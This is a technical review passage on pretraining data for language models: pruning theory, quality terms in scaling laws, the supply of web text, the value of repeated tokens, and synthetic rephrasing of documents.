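Selecting data to improve Core scores raised them by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline but lowered scores on other benchmarks by 2.1 points. Much of the 1.8-fold gain therefore comes from a better fit to the chosen tests, and a data loop that evaluated its filters on a fixed set of benchmarks could have the same problem. Selecting for many varied benchmarks avoided most of the loss but barely beat the older filter. The three methods agreed on only 19% of the documents in their top tenths, which suggests that they don't all detect a single property called quality.

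### How pruning could beat a power law

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether careful data selection could avoid the diminishing returns of a power law. They studied the perceptron, a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total.

A "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels P random inputs by the rule y = sign(T·x), and a "student" learns T from these examples. The amount of data is α = P/N, the number of examples per parameter. A briefly trained "probe" with weights J then gives each example a margin, m = J·(yx). A large margin marks an easy example, far from the probe's boundary between the two classes. Pruning keeps a fraction f of the examples, and a new student trains on those.

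With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/α. An example corrects the student only if it lies in the gap between the student's boundary and the teacher's, and this gap narrows as the student improves. Hard examples lie close to the teacher's boundary, where the gap is, so each one gives a well-trained student more information than a random example would.

Easy examples are better for a student with little data. A hard example is almost perpendicular to T, so a few of them give little information about T's direction. Easy examples have a larger component along T, so even a few give a rough estimate of its direction. Sorscher's team found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on pruned sets of small photographs. Keeping hard examples helped when the original set was large and hurt when it was small.

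If the selector always keeps the same fraction, the error eventually returns to the 1/α law, where α is the number of kept examples per parameter. If it keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows, the information in each new example levels off at about 1 nat (1.44 bits) instead of falling to zero. In this second case, the student gains about α nats per parameter. This shrinks the range of weights that still fit the data by a factor of about e^α in each dimension, so the error falls at least exponentially.

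A label with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit, so the rest of the information the student gains from each example must come from how the examples were selected. With a perfect ranking, the probe is identical to the teacher, so its choice of examples gives the student information about the teacher. The best case for pruning therefore assumes a selector that has already learned what the student is being trained to learn.

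### Finite pools and imperfect rankings

For error to keep falling exponentially with the number of training examples, the pool they are selected from must keep growing. When the student's error is ε, it is wrong on only about a fraction ε of random examples, so the selector has to search roughly 1/ε examples to find a useful one. By this rough argument, halving the error takes a fixed number of extra training examples but a pool about twice as large. Pruning therefore reduces training compute but not the amount of raw data needed, and scoring the larger pool takes extra compute.

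The ranking also has to be nearly perfect. If the probe's weights are 10° from the teacher's, the probe misclassifies 5.6% of examples. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that, with plentiful data, keeping less than 24% of the pool brings no further improvement in this case. At 20°, with 11% misclassified, the limit is 46%. Once pruning reaches the limit, error follows the power law again. The examples that look hardest to the probe lie along its boundary, which may be some way from the teacher's.

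Results on real images were more modest than the theory's best case. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs, most of the ten methods for ranking images did poorly, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative pictures, which left less to prune. A model already trained on a larger image collection needed only 10% of a smaller dataset to learn its categories, so the savings may be greater when a model has less left to learn.

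Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, point out that most methods that rank examples by a score do worse than random choice when they keep 30% or less of the data. These methods change the data's distribution, and if the best model for the pruned distribution differs from the best one for the original, a student trained on the pruned data stays worse however large the pool becomes. Sorscher's perceptron avoids this problem because its student can match the teacher T exactly, so T is the best model for any subset. A language model cannot exactly match the processes that generate web text. Ayed and Hayou suggest filling part of the training set, for example 10%, with random examples.

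Text also differs from the perceptron in that a passage may be hard to predict because it is garbled. *PPL-Factory* (2026) found that removing the hardest passages worked best when 60% to 90% of the data was kept. When less was kept, choosing partly at random from the middle of the difficulty range could do better.

### When less data is better

Sorscher's theory assumes every label is correct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends it to data with some wrong labels. The extended theory uses three weight vectors. The generator labels the training examples, the oracle selects which to keep, and the third vector defines the true labels. Label quality is measured by ρ, the cosine of the angle between the generator and the third vector, and the generator's error rate is arccos(ρ)/π.

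Dohmatob's team assumes plentiful data, a nearly perfect oracle and a fixed fraction of examples to keep. They prove that keeping hard examples is then best if the generator is also nearly perfect, and that keeping easy ones is best if it is not. A flawed generator makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary, so hard examples are the most likely to have wrong labels.

In simulations that paired a strong or weak generator with a small or large dataset, keeping only hard examples beat using all the data in just one of the four cases, a strong generator with a large dataset. The results of an ImageNet experiment matched the theorem about which examples to keep. The same model labelled the images and selected among them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. If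 the same holds for language models, the best way to select from their output will change as they improve.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected solutions and 53.3% with the full 59,000. But on the hardest questions alone, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the base model being a strong generator for most of the questions but a weak one for the hardest.

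These results only weakly support the theory. The 2024 competition had 30 questions, so the first difference amounts to a single answer. The training sets for the hard questions came from different sources, and one with 114,000 examples did worse than one with 10,000. Nobody measured ρ for the language model. The results do show that training on 1,000 well-chosen solutions can work about as well as training on 59,000 when the model already has most of the skill.

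### A scaling law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add data quality to the usual formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ).

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as quality declines. In the main experiment, the team trained small eight-layer language models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They corrupted 0% to 50% of the samples by replacing half of each sample's tokens with random ones, and defined Q as the share of samples left intact. The fitted values of β and γ were both about 0.40.

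The formula implies that D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) clean ones. Because γ/β is about 1 here, effective data falls roughly in proportion to quality, although Subramanyam's team describes the loss as less than proportional because γ is below 1. A dataset with half its samples corrupted is equivalent to a clean one about half its size, as if the corrupted samples contributed nothing, even though they kept half their tokens. Discarding them would give a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. In a second experiment, on translation, γ/β was about 0.7, so a half-corrupted dataset was equivalent to a clean one about 62% of its size.

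Random tokens are a poor stand-in for most low-quality text. They interrupt otherwise normal documents at unpredictable points, so the model cannot learn to separate them from the real text. A spam page, by contrast, is consistent throughout and may still teach vocabulary and grammar. Other pages are well written but repetitive, false or irrelevant to the task. A single number Q also cannot capture how data quality depends on the test, as the BETR results show it does. The team kept model size fixed within each task, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models tolerate bad text better.

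Mohri and colleagues found that the effect of junk data depends heavily on model size. They added two kinds of junk to a sample of Common Crawl: strings of invented words, and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both harmed a model with 15 million parameters. When trained for long enough, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Even then, its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and a larger model can apparently learn this while also learning normal word order.

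A simple linear model suggests why. Suppose the data mixes several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and the model can represent only r independent patterns. Its lowest error is the unavoidable noise plus the sum of σ_j² over all patterns except the r strongest, where σ_j is the strength of pattern j. Junk data therefore takes up room in a small model, but does no harm once r is large enough to cover all the patterns.

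False statements that look like true ones should mislead a model of any size, and the argument does not cover them. When Mohri's team searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions in four exam subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

### Looser filters for larger runs

If larger models waste less capacity on poor text, they should need less filtering, as Patel and Han also expect. The BETR experiments tested this on Nemotron-CC by keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens. The strictest filter was best at 10^20 operations, and the fitted curves put the best share at 30% by 10^23. The researchers summarise the trend as

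F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage to keep. Every tenfold increase in compute thus raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8.

The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, where this kind of selection would bring no gain, but that is a long extrapolation from four filtering levels. The researchers caution that the curve may change shape near 100%. They also found that the best share rises much more slowly when model size stays fixed and only the number of tokens grows, which is closer to how commercial developers train. Limited supply is another reason to keep a larger share of the data as training grows, since the top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, a small fraction of what large runs use.

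Filtering web text would stop helping only with far more compute than current training runs use. Mohri's team trained models repeatedly on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough passes over the data. This was partly because it was larger, as the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens to repeat. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text overtook text filtered with the RefinedWeb method after one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. A sample 15 times larger therefore took about 150 times more training. If the trend holds for a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the team's estimate for the largest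 current pretraining runs.

Both projections could be far off, but in both, the gain from a filter shrinks as compute grows. A multiplier measured in small runs therefore probably overstates the benefit for a leading model. Basic cleaning still looks worthwhile at current compute budgets.

One study, by Calian and colleagues, found instead that the best share of data to discard stayed constant between models of 50 million and 1 billion parameters. Compute grows about 400-fold over that range, so the BETR formula would raise the share kept about 4.5-fold. Calian and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from the same source as the training data, while BETR's curves measure benchmark accuracy. Much of the range they tested also lies below the smallest BETR runs. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

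### Selection learned from training results

The filter in *DataRater*, developed at Google DeepMind, learns which data is valuable from its effect on training. A rater with 50 million parameters gives each text x a score φ(x). Within a batch, text i gets the weight

w_i = e^φ(x_i) / Σ_j e^φ(x_j),

and a language model takes two training steps on the weighted batch. The system then measures the model's loss on held-out text, calculates how a small change in the rater's parameters would have altered that loss, and adjusts the rater to reduce it. To train the rater, the team used eight language models with 400 million parameters each. The finished rater simply discards the texts with the lowest scores.

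The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile, 50% for a lightly filtered version of C4 and 10% for standard C4. Low-scoring texts included garbled encodings, scanning errors, tables of numbers and private security keys. Including the compute used to score the data, a billion-parameter model at best matched the ordinary result with 46.6% less compute, a 1.87-fold gain. Training the rater takes another 58.4% of the ordinary compute for one such model. The method therefore uses more compute than it saves if only one model of that size is trained on the data, but with ten models the average would be about 59% of the ordinary compute per model.

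The improvement was small on standard C4, which strict rules had already cleaned, and on some tests the model never matched the ordinary result. This is consistent with diminishing returns to repeated filtering. But the rater's objective was to predict more text from the same source, which leaves little to gain once that source is clean. BETR achieved a further gain of 1.8 to 2.5 over an already strict filter by changing the target.

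For a data loop, it matters whether a stronger model selects better data. Sorscher's theory suggests that it should, since a more accurate ranking allows harsher pruning, but there is little evidence from text. In the BETR experiments, replacing fastText with a language model of 302 million parameters raised accuracy in identifying the top tenth of documents from 75.4% to 82.4%, but the models trained on its selections scored slightly lower, at 61.6 against 62.2. An embedding model with 1.5 billion parameters also gave worse results than smaller ones. DataRater also uses a small rater, which learns from training results instead of a stronger model's judgement. Among these small selectors, the choice of target has mattered more than the selector's size, but all of them are far weaker than a leading language model, so the experiments leave open whether such a model would do better.

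## Repeated data and the finite stock of text

A filter that keeps only the best tenth of a corpus may leave enough text for a small training run, but a larger run has to repeat that text or include worse text. The filter's value therefore depends on how much text exists and how quickly a model stops learning from repeats.

### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give the standard estimate of the stock of text. For the indexed web, they multiplied their estimate of the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a Common Crawl page. For the whole web, which includes social media and private messages, they started from the number of internet users and how much each one writes.

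| Stock | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of the text on the indexed web is duplicated or useless. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, and that repetition could stretch the usable part up to fivefold. Their main estimate of about 300 trillion tokens includes these repeats. Without repeats, 10% to 40% of the indexed web is about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. A stricter filter such as DCLM-Baseline, which keeps 2.1%, would leave about 11 trillion tokens from the whole indexed web.

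The stock grows by perhaps 0% to 10% a year, while training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected a single training run to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is optimal for training compute. Using text from private platforms would delay this by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more general text would not solve the problem either. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

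Published training sets have since grown more slowly than 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, in April 2025, 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. DeepSeek trained the two models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold a year, the largest sets would have grown from typically 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 58 trillion by 2026. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller sibling released the same day. The larger figure is weak evidence of a trend because it is so far out of line with every other entry.

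These counts are a poor measure of how much human text a model was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open model releases. Developers gave the corpus size for 37 of them, but gave an adequate breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two. A token count may also include repeats and, as K2's does, a large amount of synthetic text. The audit did not cover the leading commercial models, whose weights are not public.

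A training run on 33 trillion distinct human tokens would use between a sixth and two thirds of the usable indexed web. It would need three times as much text as the strict filter could supply from the same source. General text therefore remains available, but the best of it has become so scarce that developers must either repeat it or relax their filters.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its value each time the model sees it again. Adding up the value of all the passes gives the effective data:

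D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. D′ replaces D in the scaling law.

The first few repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5, and by then a further pass is worth only 37% as much as one over fresh text. D′ never exceeds U(1 + R*), or 16 times the unique text, however long training continues. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

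The same study applied an equivalent formula to parameters and found that surplus parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens. When text is scarce, a developer should therefore put most of any extra compute into more passes over the data. With 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule recommends reached a lower loss than one that followed the rule.

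The formula has no term for the harm that repetition can cause. A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes over the same data, where the formula predicted a loss far below the actual one.

Later work also disputes the constant. Qin and colleagues trained models for up to 64 passes and found that R* falls as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter rises:

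R* = K·(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41), with ln K = 10.93.

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, this gives an R* of about 19 for a model with 14 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. A constant R* fitted their results about 40% worse. R* falls as models grow, probably because a larger model learns more from its first pass and has less left to learn from the second. They conclude that the common advice to make four passes holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models need fewer.

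That conclusion depends on extrapolation, which can be checked against the older study. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion unique tokens, Qin and colleagues' formula implies that four passes are worth only 2.7 passes over fresh text. Their fitted scaling law then predicts a loss about 2% higher than with fresh text, but the gap measured in the older study was 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text, but it suggests that R* falls less steeply in larger models than the newer formula implies. A constant of 15 is probably still too high for the largest models, though nobody has published a measurement at their scale.

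### When a filter stops paying

Suppose that a pool holds 10 trillion tokens and that the best tenth of them are worth three average tokens each. One developer trains only on the best tenth and another on the whole pool. With R* at 15, the formula gives the effective data for each, in trillions of average tokens:

| Tokens processed | Best tenth only | Whole pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
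| 10 trillion | 23.3 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 52 trillion | 46.5 | 46.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 trillion | 47.9 | 77.7 | 0.6 |

At 1 trillion training tokens, neither developer repeats any data, so the filter gives its full threefold benefit. At 10 trillion, the first developer has made ten passes through its data and the second has made one. The two are level at about 52 trillion, when the first has seen each token 52 times and the second about five times, and the second is ahead from then on. At 100 trillion, the first has made 100 passes and has nearly reached its ceiling of 48 trillion, while the ceiling for the whole pool is 160 trillion.

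On a long run, both developers would do better to train on all the text but repeat the best tenth more often. If tokens in the best tenth are worth three each and the average across the pool is one, the remaining tokens are worth 0.78 each. After about 20 repeats, another pass over the best text adds less than a first pass over the rest, so the developer should start adding the rest at about 21 trillion training tokens. With a budget of 100 trillion, the best plan is about 28 passes over the top tenth and 8 over everything else. If the contributions from the two parts simply add, this plan gives 87 trillion effective tokens, 12% more than treating all text alike.

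The crossover point is very sensitive to R*. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues' newer formula gives an R* of about 0.7 for the best tenth. Repeating that tenth could then never make it worth more than about 5 trillion average tokens, and the whole pool would overtake it at roughly that budget. At the 33 trillion tokens of a current large run, the strict filter is better by about a third if R* is 15, and much worse if their formula is right.

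*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports such a crossover in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, rather than in language models. The models were trained on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, either unfiltered or cut by a popular filter to the tenth whose image and caption agree best. When training processed 128 million pairs in total, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair between three and four times, close to the counts in the example.

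The group also varied how much of the pool they kept. In the shortest runs, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but in the longest runs the order reversed. They conclude that choosing a filter well requires knowing how much compute the run will use. Mohri and colleagues found that raw web text overtakes filtered text after enough passes, which supports the same conclusion for language models.

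The numbers may not carry over. CLIP learns by comparing each pair with others, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossover could come much later in a larger pool. They also found that mixtures of good and bad data did not follow the simple effective-data formula. In their law, error falls as a power of the number of samples seen, and each repeat shrinks the exponent instead of reducing how much the sample counts.

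In a data loop, a better filter therefore helps most in short runs and in late stages such as mid-training, which need relatively little text. In a long pretraining run, finding another trillion good tokens may help more than ranking the existing ones more accurately.

### Learning more from the same text

Developers can also change the training method to get more from each token. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed sample of 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

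The main remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes were all tuned, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

Next, the group trained several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns, so their average prediction is better than that of any one model. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

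| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving at that limit | Largest saving measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

A saving of 3.75 means the ordinary recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to reach the same loss. The higher figure of 5.17 assumes infinitely many models of infinite size.

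Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distillation can compress it into a single model. Kim and colleagues sampled text from eight models with 300 million parameters each, then trained a new "student" model of the same size on a mixture of the samples and the original text. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. A student trained on samples from just one teacher of the same size still outperformed that teacher, as long as it also trained on the original text.

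The group also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. The group describes this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the model trained on the larger set used the reference settings, while smaller batches and repeated passes, without ensembling, raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Part of the saving therefore comes from better tuning, which might have helped with the larger set too.

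All these methods save data by using more compute. By the 6ND rule, training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 passes each, as in the group's recipe for ensembles, takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would train a billion-parameter model on about 21 billion fresh tokens, roughly 100 times as much text as the ensemble uses. While fresh text is available, the compute-equivalent gain of such an ensemble is well below 1. The methods become worthwhile only when a developer has compute left over but no more good text to train on.

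Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a smaller gain on top of strong weight decay. They trained the model to predict the next token from both the intact input and a copy with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. This roughly doubles the compute per step. With 100 million unique tokens, it lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, and with 200 to 400 million it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%.

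The same experiments show how a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order, learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

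### A constant factor or a better exponent

These savings will grow with the amount of text only if the methods raise the exponent in the scaling law. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each recipe. The exponents all lay between 0.23 and 0.24 and the loss floors between 1.89 and 1.96, which suggests that the methods save a constant factor. The gain that Xu and colleagues found from hidden tokens also stayed near 1.3 as the text doubled.

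Kim and colleagues fitted the three constants in each of their curves to only four amounts of text. Xu and colleagues trained on the same public corpus, DCLM, and their curve for infinitely large models has an exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.31. The floors from these two careful studies differ by more than 1.5 even though the text was similar, so neither study can reliably predict what happens at trillions of tokens.

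Xu and colleagues did establish that a shortage of text hurts large models more. The usual scaling law adds separate penalties for model size and data, so it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens raises the loss by the same amount in every model. In their experiments the increase grew with model size. They proposed a law that combines the two penalties before raising them to a power:

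L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Here ρ controls how sharply the limit on learning shifts from parameters to text. When the laws were fitted to the smaller datasets and used to predict the losses at 400 million tokens, the law with ρ had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form and 0.033 for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

The experiments with abundant compute also differ greatly from current practice. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every unique token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses at a time. Overfitting is a much smaller danger at that ratio, so stronger weight decay has less of it to correct. Qin and colleagues also found that repetition helps least when text per parameter is plentiful. Even if the full fivefold saving carried over, it would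 cover less than two years of growth in training sets at the earlier rate of 2.4-fold a year.

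## Synthetic text made from existing text

A developer can have a language model restate a scarce document, then train on the new versions instead of repeating the original. This can get more useful training out of a small corpus, but the rewriting takes compute. If the rewriting model is strong, the model trained on its output may also pick up some of its skills, which makes it harder to tell how much the restating itself contributes.

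### Rewriting, distillation and free generation

People use the term "synthetic data" for three practices. In rewriting, or rephrasing, a model restates a human-written document in other words or another format. The facts come from the document, so the model needs little knowledge of its own. In distillation, a model learns from the text a stronger model writes or, as with DistilBERT, from the stronger model's output probabilities. In free generation, a model receives only a topic or a few keywords and writes from what it learned in training.

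The three often overlap. A strong model that rewrites a web page may correct an error or add a missing step, so a small student model trained on the rewrite learns from the strong model as well as from the page.

Distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a teacher's text can bring large gains at first, but that the student's performance soon converges to the teacher's. Rewriting could improve even the best models, because they have not absorbed everything in their training text and a restatement may help them absorb more. Free generation brings in no outside text, so it can improve the best models only if a model can learn from its own output. Experiments in which the generator is no stronger than the student are therefore the most informative for a data loop.

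### How rephrasing works

*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a typical procedure. The model is unrelated to the K2-Horizon models. The pipeline splits a long document into short segments, because models tend to leave things out when they rewrite a long text all at once. A language model rewrites the segments in order, with its earlier output as context, and follows a prompt that asks for a particular style or perspective. The pipeline then joins the segments and checks that the result keeps the meaning of the source. Different prompts produce different versions, which the developer mixes with ordinary text for training.

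Varied restatements might teach a model more than repeats because a model that sees one passage ten times can lower its loss by memorising the exact words. Memorising helps less when the wording changes and the content stays the same. A question-and-answer version also trains the model to recall a fact in response to the kind of question people ask.

In *Leveraging Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*, Patel (2025) sees synthetic data as a way for people to build their prior knowledge of a task into training. Patel turned pretraining documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. Models trained on these pairs outperformed models trained on ordinary text with the same training compute. Part of the gain may come from a closer match to the format of the tests, as it did with BETR.

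*Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025) describes WRAP, a 2024 method that helped set the pattern for later work. WRAP used the model Mistral-7B to rewrite web pages in four styles. Student models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters learned more from the original and rewritten pages together than from the originals alone. Mistral-7B was far more capable than either student, so distillation could explain some of the benefit.

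Microsoft's Phi models, which first appeared in 2023, relied more on free generation, in the form of synthetic textbooks. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Phi-4's developers argued that textbook-style data improves reasoning in long training runs, where more web text brings diminishing returns. They also acknowledged that such data has limited grounding in fact and can make a model more likely to state falsehoods.

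### Mixing ratios and speed-ups

Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral-7B rewrote unfiltered Common Crawl pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the same crawl. The team measured each model's loss on Wikipedia text and 14 parts of the Pile.

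Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But in the longer runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as with web text alone, using a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. Textbooks alone did much worse than web text. For a billion-parameter model, a mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

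The five- to tenfold figure overstates the saving in compute. It compares models of the same size, but a developer with more compute would also train a larger model. If a billion-parameter model needs only 100 billion tokens to reach a loss that would otherwise take 500 billion to 1 trillion, the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues give a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.4 to 5.4.

The rewriting takes compute too. If source pages are about as long as their new versions, reading and rewriting them with a 7-billion-parameter generator takes about one and a half times as much compute as training the billion-parameter student. The net gain is then a factor of about 1.3 to 2.1 for one training run, or 2.9 to 4.7 if ten runs share the text. For a much larger student, the rewriting would add little to the total compute.

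These experiments also started from unfiltered web pages. Rewriting such pages in clear prose has some of the same benefit as filtering them, and Kang and colleagues did not compare the two. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, the already filtered corpus DCLM. They trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half filtered web text, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrote the text.

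| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| DCLM, with no synthetic text | 13.8 |
| Continuations of the document | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| Summaries | 13.0 |

Changing the format helped, but plain paraphrasing did not. The continuation and summary prompts come from BeyondWeb, a set of methods from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Yang and colleagues cite BeyondWeb for the claim that synthetic text can be seven times as effective as real text. Neither prompt beat DCLM here, but they are only the simplest parts of BeyondWeb.

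The average also hides large differences between tests. With a better generator, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average, roughly half the improvement from the best synthetic mixtures. Scores fell on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, though adding ordinary web text recovered some of the loss. Students trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, below the DCLM baseline.

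The two groups disagree on the best mixture. Kang and colleagues recommend about 30% rewritten text, while Niklaus and colleagues found the highest scores with 60% to 80%. Kang and colleagues tested no ratios between 20% and 50%, so their 30% figure is partly an interpolation. They also measured loss on ordinary text, which gets worse when a model trains mostly on tables and exercises, even though such training raises scores on benchmarks made up largely of questions. The best ratio therefore depends on what the developer measures, and both figures come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

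### How strong the generator needs to be

If stronger models wrote better training text, each new model could help its successor more than the previous model helped it. Kang and colleagues tested whether stronger models write better training text by training billion-parameter models on text from Llama 3 models of three sizes. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model worked better than text from the 3-billion one, but text from the 70-billion model gave no further improvement, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

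Niklaus and colleagues varied the size of both models, using the mathematics prompt throughout.

| Student | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2B | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2B | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Increasing the generator's size beyond a billion parameters brought no consistent benefit. Changing the random seed moved the scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points, enough to account for many of the remaining differences. Even the 6.2-billion-parameter student gained from a 1-billion-parameter generator, Gemma 3 1B. This does not show a weak model improving a stronger one, because Gemma was a finished model that could follow instructions and had been trained on far more text than the student's 21 billion tokens.

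Variety in the synthetic text mattered more than how closely the generating model followed the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3 produced a complete problem and solution every time, but 115 of 1,000 samples opened with identical text. SmolLM2, an open model of the same size from Hugging Face, completed only 68% of its solutions, but no opening appeared more than three times. Student models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher, averaging 16.6 over four formats, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen3's. SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, which may also have helped.

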